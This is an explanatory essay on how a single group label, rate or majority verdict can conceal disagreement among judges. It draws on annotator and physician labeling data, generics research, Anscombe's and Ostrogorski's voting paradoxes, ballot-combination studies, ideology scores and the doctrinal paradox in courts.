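# How one verdict on a group of cases hides disagreement within it

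## What a group label says and what it leaves out

A group label is one verdict, rate or description that stands for a whole set of cases. For example, a newspaper reports that voters back a party's platform, a hospital reports the share of patients who improved on a drug, or a company building a dataset marks a whole batch of documents as harmful. Each plank, patient or document could have had its own verdict, and often did before someone combined them. Combining verdicts saves work and makes large collections manageable. But a reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether the cases differ, whether the people who judged them disagreed, or whether a majority would have decided some cases differently if it had judged them one at a time. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, encountered this problem in elections. Statisticians encountered it when they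 tried to learn about individuals from district totals, as researchers who collect labels for machine learning have more recently.

### The judgment table

The problem is easiest to see in the individual verdicts, before anyone combines them. In a judgment table, each judge has a row, each case has a column, and each cell records what that judge decided about that case. A judge can be a voter, a member of a court, an annotator who labels data for pay, or a computer model. A case is any item that needs a verdict. Statisticians call such data cross-classified because every entry belongs to both a judge and a case. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label harmful language, uses this structure to look for groups of annotators who differ from others only on certain texts.

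Collapsing the table over judges reduces each column to one figure for that case, such as the share of judges who approved it. Collapsing it over cases reduces each row to one figure for that judge, such as the share of cases the judge approved. Doing both leaves a single number, the pooled rate.

Real tables have many empty cells. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from a dataset for testing medical AI. In each, a physician judged whether a model's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. A full table of 186 physicians and 29,511 cases would have about 5.5 million cells, so only about 1% of them hold a verdict, and the median case had two judges. Overall, 77% of the verdicts were "yes". Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, a figure that can't be worked out from the 77%.

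### Two groups with the same rate

Take five judges and five proposals, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. In the contested group, every proposal splits the judges three to two:

| Contested group | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Judge B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Judge C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
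| Judge D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Judge E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Share approving | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | **60%** |

In the mixed group the judges agree about everything. They all approve three proposals and all reject the other two:

| Mixed group | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five judges | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
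| Share approving | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | **60%** |

The pooled rate is 60% in both groups. Each judge's rate, averaged over cases, is also the same in both. The groups differ only in the bottom rows, which show the rate for each case, averaged over judges.

### What the label might mean

Someone could summarize either table as "the judges approve of these proposals". That sentence could mean at least five things, and which of them are true depends on the group.

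| Reading of the label | Contested group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: a majority approves each one | True | False |
| Most cases: a majority approves more than half of them | True | True |
| Average case: mean approval is 60% | True | True |
| Typical case: an ordinary proposal gets about 60% | True | False, no proposal does |
| Bundle: the judges would accept the five as a package | Unknown | Unknown |

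The average is especially suspect because it can describe a case that does not exist and can mislead a person who has to choose. *Why statistical inference from clinical trials is likely to generate false and irreproducible results* warns that the treatment that is best on average may not be the best for even a single patient. For example, suppose drug A improves half the patients by 2 units and does nothing for the rest, drug B does the reverse, and drug C improves everyone by 1.1 units. Drug C has the highest average, 1.1 against 1 for each of the others, but every patient would do better on either A or B.

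On the bundle reading, by contrast, acceptance is a collective predicate. Philosophers of language call a predicate distributive if it holds of some things only when it holds of each of them, and collective otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification*, "are on the table" is distributive and "form a circle" is collective. McKay (2006) gives the example of people surrounding a building, which no one of them does alone. A judge may accept a package that contains proposals the same judge would reject separately, so separate verdicts on the proposals do not settle how a vote on the whole would go.

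Ordinary language includes generics, which are general statements about a kind, such as "ducks lay eggs", that don't specify how many members they cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives examples that no percentage threshold can explain. People accept "ducks lay eggs" although only mature females do, but they reject "ducks are female". They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of about 1% of ticks, and reject "books are paperbacks", which is true of over 80% of books. One family of theories takes generics to describe the normal member of a kind, but people accept "sharks attack swimmers" even though a normal shark doesn't. Another takes them to express stereotypes, but the stereotype that snakes are slimy doesn't make "snakes are slimy" true. Some generics, such as "dinosaurs are extinct", apply to the kind as a whole and could not apply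 to any one member.

For group labels, the most worrying result in this literature is that people accept a generic at much lower percentages than they infer from reading one. In experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often accepted a generic about an unfamiliar animal when they knew that 50%, 30% or even 10% of the animals had the feature. People who were given only the generic and asked to estimate the percentage gave very high figures, often 100%. So an honest writer who has seen the feature in 30% of a group can use a generic that a trusting reader takes to mean nearly all of it, without either noticing the difference.

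Newer work suggests that writers contribute less to this gap when they can see the figures. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, showed 175 students the numbers for invented groups of aliens and asked how justified each generic was. The students rated generics as unjustified when few aliens had the feature and as close to a toss-up when about half did. How common the feature was accounted for 66% of the variance in their ratings. Whether the feature was dangerous, which older theories stress, mattered only when about half the aliens had it. These results are reassuring about writers, but they don't help readers who never see the numbers.

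Readers also differ in how widely they think a generic conclusion applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate the scope of various research conclusions on a five-point scale. For generic conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", psychologists rated the scope 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated it 0.48 points lower. The language models ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated it 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did.

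### Where the variation lies

A number escapes some of this vagueness, though "60%" on its own still fits both tables. What separates them is the place where the verdicts vary. Write $Y = 1$ if a randomly chosen judge approves a randomly chosen case and $Y = 0$ otherwise. Let $p_j$ be the share of judges who approve case $j$, and $p$ the average of those shares, which in a full table is the pooled rate. Then

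$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{E}[\,p_j(1-p_j)\,] + \operatorname{Var}(p_j).$$

The total variation among verdicts equals the average disagreement within a case plus the variation in approval between cases.

In the contested group every $p_j$ is 0.6. The within-case part is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and the between-case part is zero because the share is the same in every case. In the mixed group every $p_j$ is 1 or 0, so the within-case part is zero. The between-case part is $0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.096 + 0.144$, which is again 0.24.

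The totals match because verdicts that can only be 0 or 1 always have a total variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pooled rate, so any group with a 60% rate has a total of 0.24. The pooled rate therefore determines the total variance but not how much of it is within cases and how much is between them. Most real groups fall between the extremes. If half the cases get 80% approval and the other half 40%, the rate is still 60%, with 0.20 of the variance within cases and 0.04 between them.

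### Disagreement and error

Variation between cases shows that the judges, taken together, treat some cases differently from others. Variation within a case is harder to interpret, because it can come from scattered disagreement or from a consistent split between judges. If judges A, B and C in the contested group approved every proposal while D and E rejected every one, each proposal would still get 60% approval, and the within-case variance would still be 0.24. But the judges' own approval rates would be 100% or 0%, revealing two fixed camps that averaging over judges hides.

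Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a notation for these possibilities. They picture each verdict as the outcome of a hidden score,

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

for judge $i$, case $j$ and occasion $t$. Here $\mu_j$ is the correct answer for the case, and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the case for everyone, as with the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage might be the talker. The term $\rho_i$ is a judge's stable tendency, such as strictness or a lack of medical training, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary error from tiredness or distraction. For matters of opinion they add a term $\delta_{ij}$, a judge's settled view of that particular case. One person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time and another never does, and neither has made a mistake.

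True disagreement between judges comes from $\rho_i$ and $\delta_{ij}$, while $\sigma_{ijt}$ is random error. A table with one verdict per cell cannot separate a judge's settled view from random error. Separating them requires asking the same judge about the same case again.

Chew and colleagues analyzed similar data, in which four annotators had labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the annotators reviewed the labels and the written explanations for them, including their own, without knowing who had written which. When Chew and colleagues counted a departure from the consensus as an error, the error rate varied more across items than across annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted only labels that the annotators who gave them later rejected as mistakes,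 it varied far more across annotators (1.19) than across items (0.05). Four annotators are too few for the 1.19 to be very reliable. Still, the reversal shows that the same data can be described as showing either hard cases or unreliable judges, depending on whose answer counts as right.

An analyst can easily attribute variation in the physicians' verdicts to the wrong source. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion. Physicians' overall strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the criterion for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency from one occasion to another. That overstates the combined share of these two sources, because the model has no term for the individual case. The remainder must also include differences between the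 cases themselves, such as between good and bad answers judged on the same criterion.

Two judges differ on case $j$ with probability $2p_j(1-p_j)$, so the within-case variance is half the rate at which pairs of judges disagree. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so the within-case variance is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, about 60% of the variance lies within cases and 40% between them. The dataset is a good deal closer to the contested group than to the mixed one, but not as close as one would infer from the 81.8% figure.

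### Different remedies

The solution for the mixed group is to split it. Labeling three proposals "approve" and two "reject" matches every verdict in the table. This requires finding a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of proposal. Hiring more judges wouldn't help, because the judges already agree on each proposal.

Splitting the contested group doesn't help, because every part of it has the same 60% rate as the whole. The remedy depends on the source of the disagreement. More verdicts per case will tend to cancel out random slips, but if the judges belong to two camps, more verdicts will only measure the division more exactly, and the honest course is to report it. The question itself may also be at fault. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of annotator disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and includes unclear task formulation among them. Some evidence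 suggests that fixing the question helps. In the medical data, missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. But even these fixable problems explained only about 3% of the variance, so a clearer question is unlikely to produce consensus.

Medical researchers have long assumed that groups of patients are mixed without checking whether they are. The statistician Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagined a trial in which 1,000 patients each try a drug once and 700 succeed. The drug might always work for 70% of patients and never for the others, or it might work 70% of the time for every patient. A trial with one attempt per patient cannot distinguish these possibilities, yet researchers often assume the first and look for the gene that identifies "responders", which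 does not exist if the second is true.

Testing patients repeatedly can settle whether response to a drug is a fixed trait or varies from occasion to occasion. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial that gave 71 patients two different doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both, 29 to neither and 14 to the higher dose alone, all of which fits the idea of a fixed trait. The other eight responded to the lower dose but not to the higher one, which makes little sense for a fixed trait but would be expected if response varies. Senn advises testing the same patient several times before searching for subgroups.

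Losing detail is not in itself a defect in a label, since people write labels because they cannot read 60,896 verdicts. Whether the lost detail matters depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know how many of its next thousand patients will respond to a first attempt with Senn's imaginary drug needs only the 70% figure. A doctor whose patient has just failed to respond also needs to know whether the drug always works for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or works 70% of the time for every patient. A second attempt would be pointless in the first case and have a 70% chance of working in the second.

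## Voting on the whole group or on each case

A bundle vote is a single vote on all the proposals together. Predicting it from votes on the separate proposals requires an assumption about how voters judge bundles, usually that they accept a bundle if they agree with more than half of it. Under that assumption, all five judges in the contested group above would accept its five proposals as a bundle, because each judge approved three of them.

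Another group with 60% approval for every proposal would turn its package down. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give this example, in which five voters decide three unrelated issues (1 is a vote in favor, 0 a vote against):

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Voter's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
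| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Voter 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Share approving | 60% | 60% | 60% | **60%** |

Three of the five voters favor each issue, so the case-by-case majority adopts all three. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each oppose two of the three issues, so in a bundle vote they would defeat the package 3 to 2. They would also pass the opposite package, which rejects all three issues. This happens because voters 4 and 5 cast six of the nine winning votes, while the other three voters, who are the majority, cast only one each.

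### Anscombe's paradox and Ostrogorski's paradox

In 1976, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that even when a majority decides every issue, more than half of the voters can each be on the losing side of more than half of the issues. This is known as Anscombe's paradox.

Ostrogorski's paradox is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, who wrote about political parties in 1902. Suppose one party supports every proposal, its rival opposes every proposal, and each voter chooses the party they agree with on more proposals. The paradox occurs when the winning party would lose most of the separate votes on the proposals.

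Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité*, use two examples with five voters and three proposals to show that neither of the two paradoxes implies the other, though some writers have treated them as the same. In the table, YYN means yes to the first two proposals and no to the third.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Case-by-case majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
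| Anscombe only | YYN | NNN | NYY | YNY | YNY | YNY |
| Ostrogorski only | YNN | NYN | NNY | NYY | YYY | NYY |

In the Anscombe example, voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three proposals. The party that supports every proposal would win two of the three separate votes and also the election, 4 to 1, so the two methods agree about the parties. In the Ostrogorski example, the same party wins two of the separate votes but loses the election 3 to 2, so the methods disagree. Only voter 1 loses on most proposals in that example.

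Anscombe's paradox compares voters with what the majority decided, while Ostrogorski's compares them with a platform fixed in advance. Suppose an official rewords the second proposal from "build the road" to "don't build the road", so that every yes becomes a no and every no becomes a yes. Each voter still wins and loses on the same proposals, so Anscombe's paradox is unaffected. But the party that supports every proposal now opposes the road, so Ostrogorski's paradox may appear or disappear. With an odd number of proposals, the two paradoxes always either both occur or both fail to occur if the majority adopts them all or rejects them all, as in the table from Baharav and colleagues.

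Baharav and colleagues define Ostrogorski's paradox differently. For them, it occurs when the case-by-case majority loses a head-to-head vote to some other package, with each voter choosing whichever of the two matches more of their views. Anscombe's paradox is then the special case in which the winner is the exact opposite package. Mbih and Valeu's example of Ostrogorski's paradox doesn't meet this definition, because the case-by-case majority, NYY, beats all seven other packages.

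*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) describes a strict form of the platform version, in which the party that wins most of the separate votes disagrees with every voter on most issues. This can happen with three voters and five proposals. If the voters' views are YYNNN, YNYNN and NYYNN, a party that supports everything wins three of the five separate votes, but each voter agrees with it on only two proposals, so it would get no votes in an election.

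In all of these examples, the issues are logically independent. If the issues are logically linked, the majorities on separate issues can also contradict one another, which is a different problem.

### Large majorities prevent Anscombe's paradox

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, found that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur when the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote.

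The proof counts the same agreements in two ways. Let $a_i$ be the share of the $t$ issues on which voter $i$ is on the winning side, and let $m_j$ be the share of the $n$ voters on the winning side of issue $j$. Counting by voter or by issue gives the same total, so the two averages are equal:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i = \frac{1}{t}\sum_j m_j.$$

Now suppose the paradox occurs. Then some fraction $f$ of the voters, more than half, each have $a_i$ below $1/2$. The rest can have at most $a_i = 1$. The average agreement is therefore less than

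$$f \times \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-f) \times 1 = 1 - \tfrac{f}{2},$$

which is below $3/4$ because $f$ is above $1/2$. If the winning sides average three quarters or more, the paradox cannot occur.

No lower threshold would work for every group. With 21 voters and 21 issues, ten voters could win on every issue while the other eleven each win on only ten. If those eleven spread their wins evenly, 15 or 16 voters support each winning outcome. The winning side then averages about 73% of the vote, but a majority of the voters still lose more often than they win.

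Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, suggest that the rule is one reason some constitutional amendments need a three-quarters majority. That seems doubtful, since the rule is about an average over many issues and an amendment usually goes to a vote by itself. But a three-quarters majority on every issue also rules out the head-to-head version of Ostrogorski's paradox, as Baharav and colleagues show. When voters compare two packages, only the issues on which the packages differ matter, and the majorities on those issues also average at least three quarters.

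Anscombe's paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on fewer than about 41% of the issues, according to a result by Laffond and Lainé that Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite.

### Voters who line up

Even with narrow majorities, the case-by-case majority is safe if the voters' opinions have a structure that Laffond and Lainé called single-switch. A judgment table is single-switch if someone can reorder its issues, and reword some of them into their opposites if necessary, so that each voter's yeses form an unbroken run from one end. For example, the issues might run from left to right politically. Left-wing voters approve a run that starts at the left end, right-wing voters approve one that starts at the right end, and more tolerant voters approve longer runs.

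In a single-switch table, the case-by-case majority never loses a head-to-head vote. Baharav and colleagues extended this result to cases of unequal importance, provided that all voters agree on the weights. They also showed how to test whether a table is single-switch in time proportional to its size.

Their five-voter table fails this test. In the original order, voter 2 wants only the middle issue. Rewording that issue fixes voter 2's row, but then voters 4 and 5 say yes at both ends and no in the middle. Reordering doesn't help, since whichever issue goes in the middle, some voter wants only that one.

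A randomly filled table with many voters and issues almost never meets the condition. The condition is therefore useful only if real opinions line up along something like a left–right axis, which political scientists dispute.

### Looking for a package that nothing beats

Social choice theorists call a package that no other package defeats a Condorcet winner. Baharav and colleagues show that, at least when all voters weigh the issues alike, only the case-by-case majority can be one. If a package goes against the majority on some issue, changing only that issue produces a package that a majority prefers. So if the case-by-case majority loses to another package, these voters have no Condorcet winner.

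In the five-voter table, the issue-by-issue result, adopting everything, is not a Condorcet winner, so there is none. Adopting everything loses 3 to 2 to rejecting everything. Rejecting everything loses 2 to 1 to adopting the first two issues and rejecting the third, with voters 1 and 2 abstaining because each package matches two of their views. That package loses 3 to 2 to adopting everything, so the three packages form a cycle.

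For larger tables, even finding out whether a Condorcet winner exists is difficult, because each additional issue doubles the number of rival packages. With 28 issues there are 268 million, which a computer can check one by one, but with 100 there are about $10^{30}$. Baharav and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-hard, so a method that always solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the table's size) would show that P equals NP. A huge class of other difficult problems could then also be solved in polynomial time.

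They find this somewhat reassuring, because an opponent who wants to overturn the case-by-case majority will also struggle to find a package that beats it. The reassurance is limited, because a search that is hard in the worst case isn't always hard. An opponent can start with the exact opposite package, which wins in the five-voter example.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that there is always a compromise package that agrees with the case-by-case majority on more than half of the issues and gets at least as much support as opposition in a bundle vote. They also gave a polynomial-time method for finding one. In the five-voter table, a package that adopts any two issues and rejects the third wins 4 to 1.

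*The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) measures how much agreement with voters' opinions is lost in such compromises. In its example, nine voters decide seven issues, and a majority favors yes on every one. The all-yes package matches 39 of the voters' 63 opinions, more than any other package, but only four voters agree with most of it. Changing the first two issues to no lowers the matches to 37, and eight voters then agree with most of the package. With three issues, an assembly can always find a package with majority support that keeps at least five sixths of the best possible number of matches. With more than about 1,000 issues, no guarantee can be higher than roughly 79%.

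### How often the paradoxes occur

Mbih and Valeu calculated how common the paradoxes are with three yes-or-no issues, which a voter can answer in eight ways. They assumed that every division of voters among those eight ballots is equally likely, a model known as impartial anonymous culture. As the number of voters grows, the probability of Anscombe's paradox approaches 3.125%, and that of the platform version of Ostrogorski's paradox approaches 17.1875%. Both occur together about 0.78% of the time. This is a quarter of the Anscombe figure because, with three issues, the paradoxes coincide only if the majority adopts all three or rejects all three, which are two of the eight possible outcomes.

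Anscombe's paradox becomes rarer as the number of issues grows, at least when that number is odd. In simulations with 99 voters, it occurred 1.8% of the time with five issues and 0.16% with eleven. Ostrogorski's paradox became more common with more issues, and Mbih and Valeu conjecture that its probability levels off at 27% or 28%.

In another standard model, impartial culture, every voter picks one of the possible ballots at random, independently of everyone else. In a large electorate this makes almost every issue nearly a tie, so Wagner's rule gives no protection. Neither model includes parties, ideologies or any other reason for a voter's answers on different issues to be related. The 3% and 17% are therefore shares of imaginable electorates. Researchers need actual ballots to estimate how often a real town or parliament will have the problem.

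### Winning combinations that nobody chose

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker studied a related oddity, now known as the paradox of multiple elections. They compared two ways of counting the same ballots. One takes the majority on each office or proposition separately. The other treats each complete ballot as a vote for a combination and picks the most popular one. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) draws the same distinction, between an "issuewise" and a "global" plurality rule. The paradox occurs when the combination that wins issue by issue gets the fewest votes as a combination.

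In their main example, 13 voters choose a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) for president, senator and representative, in that order:

| Combination | DDD | DDR | DRD | RDD | DRR | RDR | RRD | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The Republican wins the presidency 7 to 6, and the Democrats win the other two offices by the same margin. The result is RDD, the only combination that no one voted for.

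Nine of the 13 voters, those who chose DDD, RDR or RRD, still got the winner they wanted for two of the three offices. So this is not Anscombe's paradox, and most of the 13 have little reason to complain. Brams and colleagues point out that even when a combination is nobody's first choice, there may be no more popular combination that most voters prefer to it.

Researchers studied ballots from about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County in November 1990, when California put 28 statewide propositions to the vote, on subjects from child care to term limits. Unusually, they had images of the ballots, whereas ordinary election totals don't show who split their votes. Counting only the county's votes, 11 propositions passed and 17 failed, but no voter had voted for that exact combination.

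It isn't surprising that no voter matched the result on all 28 propositions. There are about 268 million possible yes-or-no combinations, roughly 150 for every voter, so more than 99% of them would have received no votes even if every voter had chosen a different one. Abstention made a match even less likely, because between 7% and 16% of voters skipped any given proposition, and skipping even one ruled out a match. The most common choice was to abstain on every proposition (1.75% of voters), followed by voting no on every one (1.72%). Only 0.29% voted exactly as the *Los Angeles Times* recommended. With so many propositions, the fact that no one chose the winning combination is hardly any evidence about whether voters liked the outcome.

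Three of the propositions were environmental bond measures, and Brams and colleagues also analyzed these separately. The first and third passed and the second failed, so the winning combination was YNY. Fewer than 6% of voters chose it, which placed it fifth among the eight possible combinations. 26% voted yes on all three, and 25% voted no on all three.

This smaller result is much more informative because there were only eight combinations. An even spread would have given each one up to 12.5%, so the number of combinations alone doesn't explain why so few people voted YNY. About half the voters treated the bonds as a single question, for or against borrowing for the environment, and the outcome was a mixture that few voters had chosen. Still, the ballots don't record second choices. The 26% who wanted all three bonds may have been content to get two, and neither of the two popular combinations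 came close to a majority.

Two votes in the US House of Representatives in 1993 show how a mixture can win for good political reasons. The House passed President Clinton's budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in November. Only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% voted for NAFTA but not the budget, 32% for the budget but not NAFTA, and 14% against both. The winning combination was the third most popular of four, the lowest a winner can rank when there are two issues. Clinton had put together a different majority for each bill. The budget passed with support from 84% of Democrats and no Republicans, and NAFTA with support from 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats. Members who wanted only one of the bills got it, and a rule that required one coalition to back both bills might have blocked them.

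### The case for voting issue by issue

Voting on each issue separately makes the most sense when voters' preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on what happens on the others. For example, a voter who wants a new library only if the city doesn't have a stadium to pay for does not have separable preferences about the two.

If preferences are separable, the case-by-case majority has two advantages. Its outcomes match voters' opinions as often as possible, because it takes the more popular side every time. Also, as Baharav and colleagues show in their argument about Condorcet winners, if an outcome departs from it on a single issue, a majority has a reason to change that issue back. Bundle voting guarantees neither. In the five-voter table, a bundle vote between adopting everything and rejecting everything would reject three proposals that each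 have majority support.

A voter whose preferences are not separable may not know how to answer. Suppose one resident most wants a library alone, another most wants a stadium alone, and both think paying for the two together would be the worst outcome. A third resident wants both. If they vote on one project at a time, each according to their favorite plan, each project passes 2 to 1 and the city builds both, the outcome that two of the three residents like least. A vote on combinations would at least have let those two express their opposition to building both.

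Anscombe's paradox occurs in the five-voter table even if the voters' preferences are perfectly separable. The conflict is over whether to count satisfied opinions or satisfied voters. Issue-by-issue voting satisfies nine of the 15 opinions, while rejecting everything satisfies only six but pleases more voters on balance. The number of satisfied opinions is a good reason to prefer issue-by-issue voting if each issue matters about equally to everyone, but that is a strong assumption, and voters 1, 2 and 3 might reasonably object to it.

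Weighting issues by importance doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. In a construction by Baharav and colleagues, each voter divides a fixed amount of weight between two issues. For example, suppose ten voters favor the first issue and put 88% of their weight on it, while eleven oppose it and put about 73% on it. Everyone favors the second issue. By weight, the first issue passes, 8.8 to 8.0. But the eleven opponents are a majority, and each cares more about the first issue than the second, so they will vote down any package that includes it. Every package with majority support therefore goes against the weighted majority on the first issue, which carries 80% of the average voter's weight.

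Brams and colleagues don't recommend replacing elections for separate offices with votes on combinations, partly because it isn't clear how this would work for a whole Congress. They are more sympathetic to using such votes for referendums and bills with several amendments. Voters could approve as many combinations as they liked, or rank them. This seems practical for three related bond measures, since there are only eight combinations and some voters probably care how the measures fit together, but 28 propositions would have far too many combinations.

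### Moderate on average

Survey researchers face a version of this problem. They often combine a person's answers on different policies into one ideology score, in effect reducing a row of the judgment table to one number. A person who takes a centrist position on every policy scores near the middle, but so does a person who takes strongly liberal positions on half of the policies and strongly conservative positions on the rest.

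Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argued that these scores therefore measure how consistently a citizen's preferred policies fall on the same side, and that researchers had mistaken them for measures of moderation. In the 2016 published version, Broockman found that on the typical issue only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than both parties' positions. Voters with a mixture of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to support such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives. Ahler and Broockman found in 2018 that only 30% of voters preferred candidates who shared their general ideology to candidates who matched their particular mixture of views.

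In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) replied that many people in the middle really are centrists. They built a statistical model that sorts survey respondents into three types. "Downsians", named after the political scientist Anthony Downs, have a position on the left–right line that predicts their answers. "Conversians", named after Philip Converse, have real opinions that such a position doesn't predict. The third type is inattentive and answers as if at random.

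Answers can distinguish the types when three questions are ordered by how popular the conservative answer is, from least to most. Downsians who answer without error can give only the patterns LLL, LLC, LCC and CCC, where L is liberal and C is conservative. A pattern such as CLC doesn't fit. A table containing only these Downsian patterns is also single-switch, so if all voters answered this way, the case-by-case majority would never lose to another package.

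Fowler and colleagues applied the model to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans and classified about 73% of respondents as Downsian. They then checked whether the Downsians with middling scores behaved like moderates. One survey asked both whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15 an hour. These respondents were much more likely than other groups to reject both ideas, as a real centrist would. They were also less likely than liberals or conservatives to hold extreme positions, which Fowler and colleagues defined as positions that fewer than 35% of respondents took.

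Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, argue that the model was almost certain to overcount Downsians. It lets Downsians fall anywhere along a line, but it gives all Conversians the same probability of answering yes to a given question. If that single profile fit libertarians, who are conservative on economics and liberal on social issues, it couldn't also fit people with the opposite combination, and the model would tend to classify those people as Downsians near the middle of the line.

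They tested this with simulated respondents whose views on 15 policy areas were unrelated. The model classified three quarters of them as Downsian. It also labeled them moderate about twice as often as simulated people whose views followed ideology partly or entirely, even though all the groups held the same share of moderate views on individual issues. Other studies that Broockman and Lauderdale cite put the influence of ideology far lower than 73%. For example, a single dimension explains only about 30% of the variation in people's expressed opinions.

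The critique makes the 73% figure very hard to trust. It weakens the minimum-wage result less, and that result suggests that the model found at least some real centrists. The two sides also define moderation differently. Fowler and colleagues call a position extreme if few people hold it, while Broockman calls it extreme if it lies outside the range between the parties. A popular position can be extreme in Broockman's sense, so both findings could be right.

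Yes-or-no questions on many different policies are a poor way to settle this, because each answer only places a person on one side of a line. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering five or seven options on the same policy, including moderate ones, and asking the same people again later to separate settled opinions from careless answers. A candidate who moves to the center on every issue to win these voters over gives real centrists what they want. A voter who wants to repeal Medicare and raise taxes to fund Social Security may have the same average score, but would dislike the candidate's position on both.

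## When the verdict on the group must follow from verdicts on its parts

Some verdicts on a group follow logically from the verdicts on its cases. An inspector who thinks that one component of a machine is faulty can't consistently certify that every component is sound. A voter, by contrast, can accept a package while disliking parts of it.

Suppose three judges examine three cases, and each judge rejects a different one:

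| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | "All these cases are fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Every case passes 2 to 1, so a clerk who follows the majority on each case will label the group "all fine". Yet every judge thinks that label is false. They agree that the group contains a misfit case, meaning one for which the label is wrong, and disagree only about which case it is.

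*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same pattern. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so every claim has majority support, but nobody wants to give up the raise.

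The pattern also works in reverse. In an example from List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. They vote unanimously for protection but reject each reason 2 to 1.

### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In their breach-of-contract example, the court must hold the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. The judges' opinions are:

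| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Under the premise-based procedure, the court votes separately on the contract and the breach and deduces the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge works out a verdict privately and the court votes only on liability, so the defendant goes free. The doctrinal paradox is this conflict between two reasonable procedures applied to the same opinions. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) reports that Kornhauser and Sager admitted they had no clear idea how a court should proceed when it occurs.

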